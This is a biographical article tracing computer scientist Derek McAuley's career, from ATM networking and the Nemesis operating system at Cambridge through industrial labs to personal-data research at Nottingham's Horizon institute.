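# Derek McAuley: a career from Cambridge computer science to Nottingham's Horizon institute

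## Networks and operating systems at Cambridge and Glasgow, to 1997

Derek McAuley is a British computer scientist who worked first on computer networks and operating systems and later on personal data and digital policy. He is Emeritus Professor of Digital Economy at the University of Nottingham, where, according to his website, he retired in January 2024 as director of Horizon, an interdisciplinary research institute. He took a first degree in mathematics at Cambridge in 1982, then a doctorate at the university's Computer Laboratory under Ian Leslie, a networks researcher who became his regular co-author. He lectured at the Laboratory from 1990 to 1995 and held a chair at the University of Glasgow from 1995 to 1997. Most of his research in those years was on getting sound and video through ordinary computers and networks on time.

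### Sound and video on the machines of 1990

A computer network carries data in packets, short blocks that each have a header giving their destination. Packets from many senders take turns on the same line. Inside each computer, programs also take turns, managed by the operating system, the software that shares the processor, memory and devices among them. The resulting delays do little harm to files, since a file that arrives half a second late is still the same file, but they disrupt speech and video. A sound sample that arrives too late to be played on time leaves a gap, even if it arrives intact.

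The telephone network avoided the problem by reserving fixed capacity for every call, which is wasteful when traffic comes in bursts, as computer data does. Ethernet, the usual local network, shared one cable roughly equally among the active machines but guaranteed none of them a minimum capacity.

Engineers call the missing guarantee quality of service. McAuley and Leslie (1997) define it, for any shared resource, as a lower bound on the amount available and an upper bound on the wait for it. They give the example of a video source that produces 10 megabits per second at its peak and 1 on average, on a link that can carry 20. An absolute guarantee requires reserving the peak rate for each source, so the link has room for only two. An operator who assumes that the peaks will not coincide can admit many more (twenty, based on the averages alone), but risks delay or loss. The guarantee also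 has to hold from end to end, because data that crosses the network on time is of little use if the receiving computer is busy with something else.

### The thesis and the case for small cells

McAuley's thesis dealt with the network half of the problem. Optical fibre and better switching chips had made it realistic to plan networks running at gigabits per second, and McAuley (1990), in *Protocol design for high speed networks*, argued that neither telephone nor computer network designs met the needs of traffic that mixed video, voice, image and text. He submitted the thesis in September 1989 and the Laboratory issued it as a technical report in January 1990, so both years turn up in references to it. (The biographical note in the 1997 article puts the doctorate in 1988, which cannot be right if the submission date is.)

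McAuley proposed and implemented the Multi-Service Network architecture, a family of protocols for networks that use Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM). ATM carries all traffic in 53-byte cells, each with 48 bytes of data and a 5-byte header. Small cells shorten the wait for urgent data, because a link must finish sending one block before it can start another. At 100 megabits per second, an urgent cell at the head of the queue waits at most 4.24 microseconds for another cell to finish, but up to 120 microseconds for a 1,500-byte packet, the usual Ethernet maximum. These delays add up over several switches. However, headers take up more than 9 per cent of the line's capacity, and a 1,500-byte packet must be split into 32 cells, which the receiver has to reassemble.

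ATM also relies on virtual circuits. The machines at either end first set up a path through the network, and each cell then carries only a short number that identifies the path. In *Fairisle*, Leslie and McAuley (1990) summarised McAuley's architecture, in which guarantees and priorities belong to circuits, and a circuit's number can identify a single program or even one thread within it. Streams can delay one another wherever they merge, but if the number identifies the program directly, the receiving computer needs only one such merging point. Leslie and McAuley conceded that a network could instead put a full address in every cell, but they thought circuits were the more natural way to measure what a stream used against what it had been promised.

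McAuley also wanted to connect networks of different kinds and under different owners, so he included an internetworking layer comparable to the Internet Protocol. He designed parts of the protocols for hardware, since software might not keep up with the fibre.

### Fairisle

Leslie and McAuley began building such a network, which they named Fairisle, in October 1989 with money from the Science and Engineering Research Council and HP Laboratories in Bristol. It was a local network, meant to serve a building or a site. They had to make the switches first, but their aim was to study how to manage the whole network rather than to perfect a switch.

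The switch had 16 inputs and 16 outputs, connected through eight small crossbars in two stages of four. Each crossbar had four outputs, so two bits at the front of a cell steered it through each stage, and four bits selected one of the 16 final outputs. When two cells needed the same link, one went through and the other stayed at its input for another attempt. A signal sent back to the input indicated whether its cell had arrived. Leslie and McAuley called the switch a network simulator "that happens to move user data". Each port had its own controller with an ARM processor, a general-purpose chip, so the researchers could try out new rules for queues and priorities by changing software.

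Four years later, Black, Leslie and McAuley (1994) reported on the project in *Experiences of building ATM switches for the Local Area*, crediting eight other members of the team. Keeping blocked cells at the inputs is cheap but wastes capacity, because one stuck cell can hold up those behind it. To compensate, they ran the switch's interior at 160 megabits per second per port and the outside lines at 100. They put the achievable use of the lines at about 87 per cent for uniform random traffic, even with the simplest first-come, first-served queues. They described this traffic pattern as hypothetical, and real traffic is burstier.

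They also measured the port controllers. Headers and framing leave room for at most 87.3 megabits of data per second on a 100-megabit line. An early controller sustained 73.4. The third version, with a faster processor and redesigned firmware, reached the full 87.3. Black and colleagues reported that above 40 to 50 megabits per second, depending on how bursty the traffic was, moving cells still left the processor no time for its other programs, such as those that managed the switch.

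A trial outside the building connected a video system at University College London to one in Cambridge through two Fairisle switches and a 34-megabit circuit. Cambridge's older ring network used cells with 32 bytes of data, so the switches repacked the data from every three ring cells into two Fairisle cells, which carried 48 bytes each. The interface to the ring limited the connection to about 3 megabits per second, which was enough for the video.

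### The Desk Area Network

Fairisle could deliver a video stream to a computer on time, but the stream then had to cross the bus, the shared wires that link processor, memory and devices. On a bus, as on a shared network cable, one transfer can delay another, so a long disc transfer can hold up a video frame. In *The desk area network*, Hayter and McAuley (1991) proposed extending the ideas of high-speed networks to the inside of the machine. In the workstation that followed, a Fairisle switch replaced the bus, and even the processor and main memory communicated by ATM cells.

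Barham, Hayter and colleagues, including McAuley and Ian Pratt, described the demonstration machine in *Devices on the Desk Area Network* (1994). Its camera cut the picture into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and sent them as cells directly to the display, or through the network port to another machine. The processor set up the connection and loaded the camera with a repeating schedule of 50 entries, one for each field in a second of British television video. After that, it intervened only when the schedule had to change. The camera compressed each group of tiles separately, so a lost cell spoiled only a small patch of the picture. The display hardware prevented one stream from drawing in another's window.

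Fairisle's inputs could always detect when a cell had failed to get through the switch, and could send it again. This turned out to be essential here, because a computer cannot lose part of its own memory traffic. Some other switch designs discard cells inside the switch when they overload, on the assumption that this will be rare, which is tolerable for a telephone call.

The results demonstrated feasibility more than speed. Barham and colleagues concluded that connecting a device to the switch was no more complex than connecting it to a standard bus, and that the switch could carry media streams and memory traffic together. McAuley and Leslie reported a memory access time of 5 microseconds, which was in line with mid-range workstations when they built the system but clearly dated four years later. They also found that sending video straight into the processor's cache would need a more flexible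 cache controller than theirs. Barham and colleagues noted similar work outside Cambridge, in the ViewStation project.

### Pegasus and Nemesis

Cambridge and the University of Twente in the Netherlands worked on the software in Pegasus, a project under the European research programme ESPRIT. Mullender, Leslie and McAuley (1994) observed in *Operating-System Support for Distributed Multimedia* that network designers had been willing to start again to support multimedia, with ATM for example, while operating-system designers had mostly added features to existing systems. The Pegasus project designed a new operating system, Nemesis. The main account of it is *The Design and Implementation of an Operating System to Support Distributed Multimedia Applications* (1996), by Leslie, McAuley, Richard Black, Timothy Roscoe, Paul Barham, David Evers, Robin Fairbairns and Eoin Hyden.

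Leslie and colleagues set out to eliminate what they called crosstalk, where one program's load disturbs another's timing. Its most obvious source is the processor. Many systems rank programs by priority, but priorities work only if someone has analysed the whole mix of programs in advance, and on a desktop computer the mix changes all the time. Nemesis instead used shares of processor time. Its standard scheduler, Atropos, gave each program with a contract a slice *s* of processor time in every period *p*. A separate manager handed out the contracts and kept the sum of all the fractions *s*/*p* below 1. Among the programs with some of their slice left, Atropos ran the one whose current period would end soonest. Leslie and colleagues relied on a known result that this rule meets every deadline as long as the total stays within the processor's capacity.

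Suppose an audio program has a contract for 1 millisecond of processor time in every 5, a video program has one for 10 in every 40, and a long compilation has none. The contracts take up 45 per cent of the processor's time. Audio runs first, for 1 millisecond, because its period ends first. Video then runs until the fifth millisecond, when audio gets its next turn. Video has had its full 10 milliseconds by the thirteenth, and from then on the compilation runs whenever audio is idle, getting 22 of the 40 milliseconds. If the user starts nine more compilations, all ten share those 22 milliseconds, and the sound and picture are unaffected. The designers could also reserve a share for ordinary programs as a group, so that media programs did not starve them.

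In most operating systems, programs hand much of their work to shared servers, so dividing the processor fairly among programs is not enough. If one window server draws on the screen for every program, a video player's request may wait behind a heavy user's, and the system counts the drawing time as the server's, whichever program asked for it. Nemesis therefore had a very small kernel and moved as much of this work as possible into libraries that ran inside each program, using that program's share of the processor. The Desk Area Network had already led the designers towards this approach, because it forced them to separate setting up a transfer from carrying it out. On an ordinary workstation, Nemesis let a program write directly to its own part of the screen, much as the camera had done.

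Mullender and colleagues expected users to adjust the shares themselves, just as they resize windows, and programs to adapt to whatever they received. By December 1997 the system had a control panel for setting the shares, which Pratt described in *The Nemesis OS Demonstration* (1997).

The published evidence that Nemesis worked is uneven. Leslie and colleagues reported that drawing inside the program reduced crosstalk "enormously" when ordinary programs competed with video, but they gave no figures, although this was the point of the design. They did time calls between programs on an otherwise idle machine. Most took about 30 microseconds, compared with published figures of 88 for Mach and 122 for Opal, two other research systems, on the same hardware. A fifth took 55 microseconds or more. Nemesis also did not yet have full memory protection between programs, though Leslie and colleagues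 estimated that adding it would require only a few operations, each taking under a microsecond.

### What became of the ideas

Ethernet, not ATM, became the standard local network, though many in the industry had expected otherwise. *Overview of Implementing ATM-Based Enterprise Local Area Network for Desktop Multimedia Computing*, by Hou, Tassiulas and Chao, described manufacturers developing ATM products for the desktop. The Cambridge papers suggest some of the reasons Ethernet prevailed. One is the cost of switching to ATM. *Private ATM Networks* (Greaves and McAuley, 1992) made the case for ATM inside organisations, but its plan required a new interface and new protocol software in every computer. Another is that the official procedures for setting up circuits were unattractive even to enthusiasts. Black and colleagues wrote that they were contributing to the next standards in the hope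 "that we never have to implement" the current ones.

Faster networks also reduced the advantage of cells. Pratt's demonstration PC of 1997 had both a 155-megabit ATM card and a 100-megabit Ethernet card. At a gigabit per second, a 1,500-byte packet occupies the line for only 12 microseconds, so splitting it into cells gains much less. It is hard to say how much this influenced buyers, but the researchers themselves had stopped regarding cells as essential. Leslie and colleagues noted that Internet networks could also keep streams apart, by sorting packets on arrival and queueing them fairly, and McAuley and Leslie wrote in 1997 that choosing an ATM-style interconnect might be "a matter of taste". They still favoured scheduling under software control, with predictable behaviour under overload.

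HP Laboratories built an experimental switch, Sapphire, around the Fairisle design. AT&T Laboratories Cambridge (2002) described a network of about 60 ATM switches that still set up its circuits with MSNL, the network layer of McAuley's architecture.

Nemesis moved with him to Glasgow, which became a partner in the follow-on project, Pegasus II. The *ARM Port Report* of June 1997, by Black, who was by then attached to both universities, described a version for ARM processors. McAuley's other Glasgow papers included one with Satnam Singh and Jonathan Hogg on reconfigurable hardware and one on synchronising digital audio across an ATM network. In July 1997 he returned to Cambridge to help found Microsoft's research laboratory there. Work on Nemesis continued without him. Hand's *Self-Paging in the Nemesis Operating System* extended the guarantees from processor time to memory in 1999, and by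 2000 the University of Cambridge's *Nemesis* page offered a pre-release for anyone to download.

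## Industrial laboratories and start-ups, 1997 to 2008

McAuley spent most of the next twelve years in industry, at three corporate laboratories in Cambridge and then at two start-ups. He kept working on how programs and users should share a network, but switched from reserving capacity in advance to studying prices. From about 2001 he also worked on switches that handle light directly.

### Microsoft Research Cambridge

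In December 1996 Microsoft asked Roger Needham, Cambridge's professor of computer systems, to run its first research laboratory outside the United States. Rubin (1998), in *Profile*, listed McAuley and Chuck Thacker, a co-inventor of Ethernet, among Needham's first recruits. Press reports from 1998 called McAuley assistant director, while Wikipedia calls him deputy director. Durham (1998), in *View from the Fens Windows*, called him one of Needham's two "chief lieutenants".

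Microsoft announced a budget of £50 million over five years for the laboratory. Needham told Salon, in *Bill's don*, that the figure was "a metaphorical statement that there's enough money", and complained that the publicity had made it sound much bigger than it was. The laboratory had 13 researchers when Salon's reporter visited in 1998, and about 15 by June that year.

Microsoft's only firm instruction was not to duplicate work at its headquarters in Redmond. Needham and McAuley settled on five areas: networking, security, decision theory, information retrieval and the theory of programming languages. McAuley told Salon that he and Needham already worked on some of these, and the others depended on whom they could hire. They had no plans for programming-language theory until Luca Cardelli, a leading Italian specialist, walked past while they were having coffee in the university's Computer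 Laboratory. They recruited him, and two more specialists followed. Needham told Durham that he wanted to limit the laboratory to about 50 people, because up to that size it would need no departments and researchers could change subject freely.

The laboratory also had at least $500,000 a year to spend on outside research. McAuley went to Dublin with Needham to announce the first award, a two-year fellowship shared with the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies. He told The Irish Times (*Microsoft's Cambridge lab still under the microscope*) that the institute's strength in applied probability made it a natural partner. His own main project at Microsoft also drew on applied probability.

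### A price for congestion

Most Internet traffic in the 1990s used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). A TCP sender speeds up until a router, one of the machines that pass packets between networks, runs out of room and drops a packet. The sender then halves the amount of data it keeps in transit. Because every sender follows the same rule, users with greater need get no better service. Live sound and video often avoid TCP, and then get no standard warning of congestion.

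Engineers had proposed Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), in which a router marks packets as it fills up and the receiver reports the marks to the sender. They wanted senders to treat a mark exactly like a lost packet. *Congestion Pricing for Congestion Avoidance* (Key, McAuley and colleagues, 1999) proposed treating a mark as a charge and letting each sender decide how to respond. Frank Kelly and Richard Gibbens at Cambridge had developed the theory. The Microsoft group worked out how to apply it to ordinary Internet traffic and tested it in simulation.

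The right price for a packet is the extra cost it imposes on everyone. If a link carries a load *y* and congestion on it costs *C*(*y*), measured in lost packets for example, the price *p* is the slope of that curve, d*C*/d*y*. The price is negligible on a quiet link and rises as the link fills. Suppose a user values a sending rate *x* at *U*(*x*), with each additional packet worth a little less than the one before. If the user pays *px*, their best rate is the one at which one more packet is worth exactly *p*. A planner maximising the total value to all users, minus the cost of congestion, would choose the same rates. In the model, self-interested users therefore reach the best overall allocation, and the network needs no information about how much they value their traffic.

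The main strategy that Key and colleagues tested was called willingness to pay. Each sender has a budget of *w* marks per second and adjusts its rate according to

d*x*/d*t* = κ(*w* − *px*),

where κ controls how fast it reacts and *px* is the number of marks it receives per second. It speeds up when it is under budget and slows down when it is over, until *x* = *w*/*p*.

Suppose Ann has a budget of 1 mark per second and Bob has 2, on a link that can carry about 60 packets per second. Their rates, 1/*p* and 2/*p*, add up to 60 when *p* is 0.05, so the router marks one packet in 20. Ann gets 20 packets per second and Bob gets 40. If Bob doubles his budget to 4, the router marks one packet in 12, Bob gets 48 and Ann drops to 12. If Bob leaves, the router marks one packet in 60, and Ann gets the whole link while still receiving 1 mark per second.

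Key and colleagues' simulation came close to these proportions. Eight senders with budgets from 1 to 8 shared a link of 80 packets per second with one ordinary TCP sender for 120 seconds. The senders with budgets of 1 and 2 got 1.8 and 3.8 packets per second, and received 120 and 240 marks, exactly what they had budgeted for. The TCP sender got 8.2 packets per second and received 837 marks, whereas the sender with a budget of 7 got 14.0 packets per second for almost the same number of marks. Key and colleagues described TCP's extra cost as slight, which better fits their second run, where the TCP sender also reacted to marks and got 12.0 packets per second for 845 marks. They cautioned that the simulator needed more checking before anyone relied on its absolute figures.

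Gentler reactions were possible because marks are typically at least ten times as frequent as losses. Deciding which packets to mark was harder. Ideally, a router would mark every packet that contributed to a loss, starting from the moment its queue began to build, but by the time it drops a packet, some of those packets have already left. Key and colleagues suggested approximations, such as marking the right number of later packets instead. In the simulation, the router marked every packet in its queue once the queue was more than 80 per cent full.

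They also let a computer choose which of its streams should respond to a congestion mark. For example, a video call could respond to congestion on its sound channel by reducing the picture quality. They joked that the obvious policy for a university was to pass all the congestion experienced by faculty on to the students.

Key and McAuley (1999), in *Differential QoS and Pricing in Networks*, went further and argued against prescribing any single strategy. With fixed budgets, the load on a link still depends on how many people use it. In their model of a link with a capacity of 100, senders with a budget of 1 pushed the load above capacity as their numbers grew, while a budget of 0.05 kept it below about 90. They proposed to test the idea with an online game in which players would connect to a simulated network and attempt tasks such as transferring a file by a deadline at the lowest cost.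 They also wanted the network to survive players who might try to do as much damage as possible.

The prices need not involve money. A company could give its staff different allowances of tokens, much as mainframe operators used to ration computer time. But if users are charged nothing for marks, they have no reason to slow down. Crowcroft (2001), in *"congestion" avoidance*, a message to a mailing list for network researchers, wrote that paying customers prefer stable, predictable prices to low ones, and that congestion prices could swing wildly when crowds rush to a popular site. Key (2001), in a reply under the same title, wrote that the signal and the bill can be separate, as they are with electricity. A provider could absorb the fluctuations and charge a flat rate. Customers would then be protected from the changing price but would have no reason to respond to it, so the provider's own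 software would have to respond instead.

McAuley took the idea back to operating systems with Rolf Neugebauer, a researcher at Glasgow. In Nemesis, a central manager allocated shares of the processor. Neugebauer and McAuley (2000) simulated a system that instead sent programs congestion prices and left them to cut their own demands. The two later proposed pricing battery power in the same way.

Microsoft continued to develop congestion pricing without him. Microsoft's *Cows, Cars, and the Internet* credits Peter Key, Richard Black and others with implementing it. The company's patent, *System and method for controlling network demand via congestion pricing* (Barham, Black and colleagues, 2007), does not list McAuley as an inventor.

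### The Marconi laboratory

In March 2000, while McAuley was still at Microsoft, the telecommunications manufacturer Marconi agreed to fund a £40 million communications centre at Cambridge. Times Higher Education reported that £10 million was for a building, £18 million for university research and £12 million for a Marconi laboratory inside the building. The University of Cambridge named Ian Leslie, Frank Kelly and Stewart Lee as the project's leaders.

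He joined Marconi in January 2001 to set up the company's laboratory, according to the programme for his *Some Futures in Broadband Communications* (2002), a day of lectures at the University of St Andrews. He was still at Marconi when he gave the lectures on 14 March 2002. His slides for one of them, *Networking with Revd Bayes*, give his titles as senior vice president of Marconi and director of Marconi Labs Cambridge. Intel and the university later called him a "founding member", which if anything understates his role. His own website omits Marconi and lists Intel directly after Microsoft.

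The laboratory worked on optical switching, network management and machine learning for networks. It was supporting three doctoral students at the time of the lecture, with four more to come. McAuley used the lecture to argue that routers should weigh reports of failure as evidence. His example was a link that works 99.99 per cent of the time and a message reporting that it has failed. Faulty software also produces such messages. Suppose that it does so 1 per cent of the time, and that real failures are always reported. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the link is really down is about 1 per cent after one message. A second independent message raises it to 50 per cent and a third to 99. A router that reacts to the first message will usually reroute traffic unnecessarily, but one that waits for the third loses time when the failure is real.

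The wider plan was already in trouble. The University of Cambridge's *Report of the Council on the construction of a Marconi Building* (June 2000) had made clear that the university and Marconi had only a non-binding memorandum. The market for telecommunications equipment then collapsed. Marconi's shares fell from £12.50 in August 2000 to 33 pence in autumn 2001, and the company announced a record loss of £5 billion, according to Physics World's *Marconi's painful centenary* (2001). In September, *Cambridge project with Marconi under review* (Davis, 2001) reported that the university denied the plan had collapsed but admitted it had not received full payment for the building. Marconi had announced its withdrawal by 10 May 2002, according to Times Higher Education's *Lab gloom mars hi-tech opening* (2002).

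Construction never began. In July 2003 the university's Council proposed a photonics and electronics centre for the site instead, citing the "change in the financial circumstances of Marconi plc". The part of the deal that survived was a professorship of communications systems, which Marconi had offered £1.9 million to endow. Jon Crowcroft, the critic of congestion pricing, came to hold it.

### Intel Research Cambridge

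McAuley founded Intel's Cambridge laboratory in July 2002, two months after the news of Marconi's withdrawal. It opened officially on 6 March 2003 in the Computer Laboratory's new building. Intel already had three such laboratories, which it called lablets, beside universities in Seattle, Berkeley and Pittsburgh. David Tennenhouse, the Intel vice president in charge of research, had written an article on ATM with Leslie and McAuley ten years earlier.

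Intel (2003) planned for 20 to 25 of its own scientists to work on open projects with an equal number of university staff, students and visitors. Leslie, speaking for the university, welcomed a company that saw the benefit of putting its results in the public domain. Intel's laboratory at a university in Barcelona, by contrast, did proprietary research on microprocessors. In Cambridge, Intel wanted to study networks and the software for large numbers of small connected devices, and its plans ranged from mathematical models of traffic to optical switching.

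Long-distance networks send data as light. A conventional switch converts the light into electrical signals to read and redirect the data, then converts it back, which is expensive and uses a lot of power. An optical switch keeps the data as light. The main difficulty is that light is hard to store. Unlike Fairisle, an optical switch has no memory to hold blocked traffic, so electronics must set up a clear path before the packet arrives.

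By 2002, McAuley had begun publishing on optical components with the Cambridge engineers Ian White and Richard Penty, and the collaboration continued at Intel. The group used semiconductor optical amplifiers as gates. These chips amplify light when a current flows through them and absorb it when the current stops. The researchers also used wavelength striping, which spreads each packet over several colours of light in the same fibre, so that one gate can switch them all at once. For example, ten colours carrying 10 gigabits per second each give a total of 100 gigabits per second.

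In an experiment presented at a European conference in 2004, the group routed packets at 80 gigabits per second, with a programmable chip running the control scheme at 100 megabits per second. The electronics therefore handled signals 800 times slower than the data and never had to read the data itself. The gates still had to be quick, since a 1,500-byte packet lasts only 150 nanoseconds at 80 gigabits per second. The same year, the group described a related device that could change its setting within nanoseconds. They had reached 100 gigabits per second by 2005, and in 2006 they published an analysis of how large a switch with a single stage of gates could be made. Most of these papers have seven to nine authors, and McAuley usually appears near the end of the list, which suits a laboratory director but makes his own contribution hard to judge.

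He worked for Intel in Oregon from August 2005 to August 2006, and recalls that Intel shut the Cambridge laboratory during that time. However, the press first reported the closure on 26 October 2006, and described it as planned. Intel may have made the decision while he was away and announced it later, or he may be remembering the dates imprecisely.

Intel reportedly closed the laboratory to cut costs. Physics Today's *Intel to close Cambridge research centre* (2006) quoted The Register, a technology news site, which linked the closure to a streamlining of the company under its chief executive, Paul Otellini. Edupage (2006), summarising the same story, added that Cambridge had fewer staff than the three American laboratories and so comparatively high running costs. Employees could look for other jobs at Intel or leave. White, by then head of the university's School of Technology, said that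 the research would probably have led to important advances. He had co-authored much of the optical work, so he knew the research well but was not a neutral judge of it.

### XenSource and Netronome

McAuley then moved to XenSource, a start-up built around the Cambridge hypervisor Xen. A hypervisor is software that lets several operating systems run on one physical machine, each in its own virtual machine. A company can use it to replace several half-idle servers with one, and a crash in one virtual machine leaves the others running.

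The standard PC processors of the time made this awkward, because some of their instructions did not work properly when an operating system lacked full control of the machine. Xen's designers made small changes to each operating system so that it called the hypervisor to carry out those operations, with little loss of speed. The hypervisor did as little as possible beyond dividing up the processor, memory and devices. Nemesis had followed a similar principle, and early versions of Xen included the Nemesis processor scheduler, Atropos, as an option.

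Ian Pratt, who had worked on the Desk Area Network with McAuley, led the Xen project at the Computer Laboratory. The first main paper on Xen, in 2003, had nine authors, including Paul Barham, by then at Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory, and Neugebauer, by then at Intel's. McAuley was not one of them. He did not invent Xen, but he had colleagues throughout the project and ran a laboratory that contributed to it. Pratt and others founded XenSource to sell products based on the software, which remained free for anyone to use. Citrix, an American software company, bought the start-up in 2007 for about $500 million. McAuley mentions XenSource on his website but gives no job title or dates, so it is unclear how much he contributed to its products or its sale. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Derek McAuley FREng* includes virtualization among the fields to which his work contributed,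 but does not name Xen.

McAuley was chief technology officer of Netronome, which designed processors and cards for handling network traffic at high speed. The company specialised in flow processing. A flow is a series of packets that belong to the same exchange, such as one download, and a device can recognise them by their shared addresses, port numbers and protocol. A firewall that inspects every packet from scratch repeats a lot of work. A flow processor examines the first few packets closely, records its decision in a table, and handles the rest by looking up that entry. It also stores information about earlier packets, so it can detect an attack split across several of them.

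The two kinds of work suit different hardware. Many small processor cores can look up packets in parallel, while a general-purpose processor is better at the occasional difficult decision. McAuley gave a keynote address on this division at a conference on network hardware in November 2008.

When several virtual machines share a network card, the hypervisor normally has to handle every packet, which takes up much of the processor's time at high speeds. In December 2008 McAuley, Neugebauer and seven co-authors presented a paper on self-virtualizing devices, each of which appears to the computer as several devices. The hypervisor assigns one of these to each virtual machine and does not handle the data itself. The camera on the Desk Area Network had worked on much the same principle 14 years earlier.

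## Nottingham and the Horizon institute, from 2009

McAuley joined the University of Nottingham in 2009 as professor of digital economy and director of a new research institute, Horizon. He still worked on operating systems, but now wanted to give people a secure place to keep data about themselves. Over the following decade, personal data became his main subject.

### The research hub and the doctoral centre

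In April 2009 the science minister, Lord Drayson, announced three digital economy research hubs, at Nottingham, Newcastle and Aberdeen. The government planned to make broadband available to everyone, and the hubs would develop ways to use it. Digital Health's *Hubs create technology for Digital Britain* (2009) put the budget at £36 million over five years and quoted Drayson's hopes for new jobs, better public services and less waste. Nottingham concentrated on transport and the creative industries, Newcastle on social inclusion, and Aberdeen on rural communities.

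Horizon's researchers studied the data "footprints" that people leave when they use phones, websites and other digital services. According to the University of Exeter's *Current Research Projects*, the hub's partners included the BBC, Network Rail and the theme park Alton Towers. Horizon's early work included papers McAuley co-wrote in 2011 on photographic souvenirs for theme parks and on amusement rides that riders control by breathing.

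In *About us*, McAuley described Horizon as an initial £40 million investment by Research Councils UK (RCUK), the university and more than 100 academic and industrial partners. The hub's grant was about £12.6 million and the doctoral centre's £5.7 million. If those two grants made up all of RCUK's share, more than half of the £40 million came from the university and the partners.

The hub employed researchers on projects with outside partners, while the Centre for Doctoral Training prepared PhD students to work in the same field. Besides writing a thesis, its students took taught modules, carried out practical research projects and did internships in industry. The University of Nottingham's *Environment template (REF5)* described Horizon as the only digital economy centre in Britain with both a research hub and a doctoral training centre. One graduate, Lachlan Urquhart, became a research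 fellow at Horizon and wrote several papers with McAuley on law and smart homes. The original plan was to train 100 students. By October 2025 more than 190 had graduated, according to Horizon's *A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025).

### MirageOS

In 2009 Horizon began funding MirageOS, a joint project with the systems researchers at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory. According to Horizon's *Mainstreaming Unikernels*, MirageOS was originally meant to be a small, secure base for a personal data store that could run anywhere from a data centre to a phone. Madhavapeddy, Mortier and six colleagues, including McAuley, presented the design in *Turning Down the LAMP* (2010). LAMP stands for Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP, a common set of software for running websites.

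An application on a rented cloud server usually runs on a language runtime, which runs on a full operating system such as Linux, which runs on a hypervisor. Much of that operating system is unnecessary on a machine that does only one job. With MirageOS, the programmer writes the application in the OCaml language, and the compiler combines it with only the networking, storage and other functions it needs. The result boots directly as a virtual machine on the Xen hypervisor. The group later called such a program a unikernel. Nemesis had also moved operating-system functions into libraries inside each program, but it still ran many programs side by side, whereas a unikernel runs alone in its virtual machine and the hypervisor shares the hardware between virtual machines.

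The test programs were about 600 kilobytes each, whereas Madhavapeddy and colleagues thought it hard to get a Linux system below 16 megabytes. Less code gives an attacker fewer openings, and OCaml's checks prevent common memory errors. Earlier research systems had become obsolete because they had to keep up with every change in hardware. Xen solved this problem by presenting a standard set of virtual devices.

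In a database test, Linux was faster with small records and MirageOS with large ones. The drawbacks were mostly practical. OCaml had far fewer users than PHP or Python. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, did not let customers load their own operating-system kernels, so a MirageOS program on Amazon had to start as a Linux module and then overwrite Linux.

### Dataware

In *The Dataware Manifesto*, McAuley, Mortier and Goulding (2011) considered what people might do with such a store. Companies' computers already dealt with one another directly, but customers had to read web pages and copy figures between them. McAuley and colleagues wanted software to act for individuals too. In one of their examples, a credit card company receives a payment request from Tokyo and asks a program acting for the cardholder, "Is Derek in Tokyo?" If he is, the payment has already revealed his location. If he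 is not, the company learns only that he is elsewhere, and can stop the fraud without seeing his calendar or his phone's location.

They proposed leaving people's data with the companies that held it and giving people control over its use. They rejected making companies send people all their data and keep no copies, because few people want to maintain and back up a complete archive, a single store is a target for thieves, and the law requires banks to keep records.

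Each person would have a catalogue of the organisations that held data about them. A company that wanted to use the data would submit a program to the catalogue, specifying the data source, the code, the schedule for running it and the destination of the result. If the person agreed, the catalogue would sign all four with a secret it shared with the source. The source would check the signature, run the program and log the data it used. If the company later altered the code or the schedule, the signature would no longer match.

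McAuley and colleagues had built a prototype catalogue and an adapter for Facebook, and were working on the first applications. Most people cannot read code, so the system needed a reliable way to tell them what a program would reveal. This was the hardest part, and it remained unsolved. The researchers wanted to automate this step, but their first applications relied on manual signing.

### Human-data interaction

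*Human-Data Interaction* (Haddadi, Mortier and colleagues, 2013), a report that McAuley co-wrote, proposed a new field of research. The name follows human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. But people seldom set out to interact with data about themselves. A loyalty card records what its owner buys, a company infers something from the record and acts on it, and other companies may use the inference in their own analyses.

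Haddadi and colleagues argued that informed consent means little when people do not know how much data exists about them. They wanted people to be able to inspect and correct the data, and to influence the inferences that companies draw from it. They recognised that this would be difficult because companies treat their methods of analysis as trade secrets and most people find these systems too dull to think about.

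A year later, *Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2014), a longer paper that McAuley also co-wrote, organised the field's problems under three principles: legibility, agency and negotiability. Legibility means that people can see what data others collect about them and understand how it is processed. Agency means that people can manage the data and others' access to it. Negotiability covers the social side, since data often concerns several people. A household's electricity readings, for example, reveal something about everyone who lives there, so one member's permission may not be enough.

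### Databox

In *Personal Data* (2015), Chaudhry, Crowcroft and colleagues, again including McAuley, proposed the Databox, a device that would put these principles into practice. It might be an enhanced home broadband router. Much of a person's data could stay with the companies that held it, while the box kept an index and controlled access. It would also store data that its owner did not want to send to any cloud service.

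Suppose an energy adviser needs a household's weekly electricity use to recommend a tariff. The meter takes a reading every minute, or 10,080 a week, and the readings show when people get up, go out and go to bed. The adviser's program requests permission from the Databox to add up seven days of readings once a week and send the adviser the total. Once the household agrees, the box runs the program at home, sends out only the total, say 70 kilowatt-hours, and logs what it has done. If the household later withdraws permission, the program stops, and the adviser has only the totals already sent.

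The permission has to cover how often the adviser can request the total, as well as the total itself. If the adviser could request a new seven-day total every minute, it could subtract each total from the next and learn a lot about individual readings. Chaudhry and colleagues suggested that a Databox might also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that they reveal less about any one record.

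The first objection, which McAuley had raised in 2011, is that people do not want to maintain a data store at home. Leaving most of the data elsewhere reduces the work, but someone still has to keep the box running and secure, and a break-in could expose more than a break-in at any single company. Chaudhry and colleagues replied that only the owner would hold the encryption keys, and that the owner could always unplug the box. They planned to use open-source software, including MirageOS, to limit how much code owners had to trust. Their reply addresses security better than maintenance, about which they said little except that running costs had to be acceptable.

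Companies might also refuse to give up raw data. An advertising business has little reason to accept a weekly total if it can get every reading. Chaudhry and colleagues agreed that a system that ignored advertisers' interests would fail, and they expected Facebook and Gmail to go on receiving personal data. They hoped to attract companies by offering access to data held by other firms and lower legal risk, much as online shops use services such as PayPal to avoid handling card details. Users who refused access to their data could pay instead, though Chaudhry and colleagues did not know how many would. Lower legal risk might persuade a company that needs an occasional answer, like the energy adviser, but it is a weaker incentive for one that makes its money from the data.

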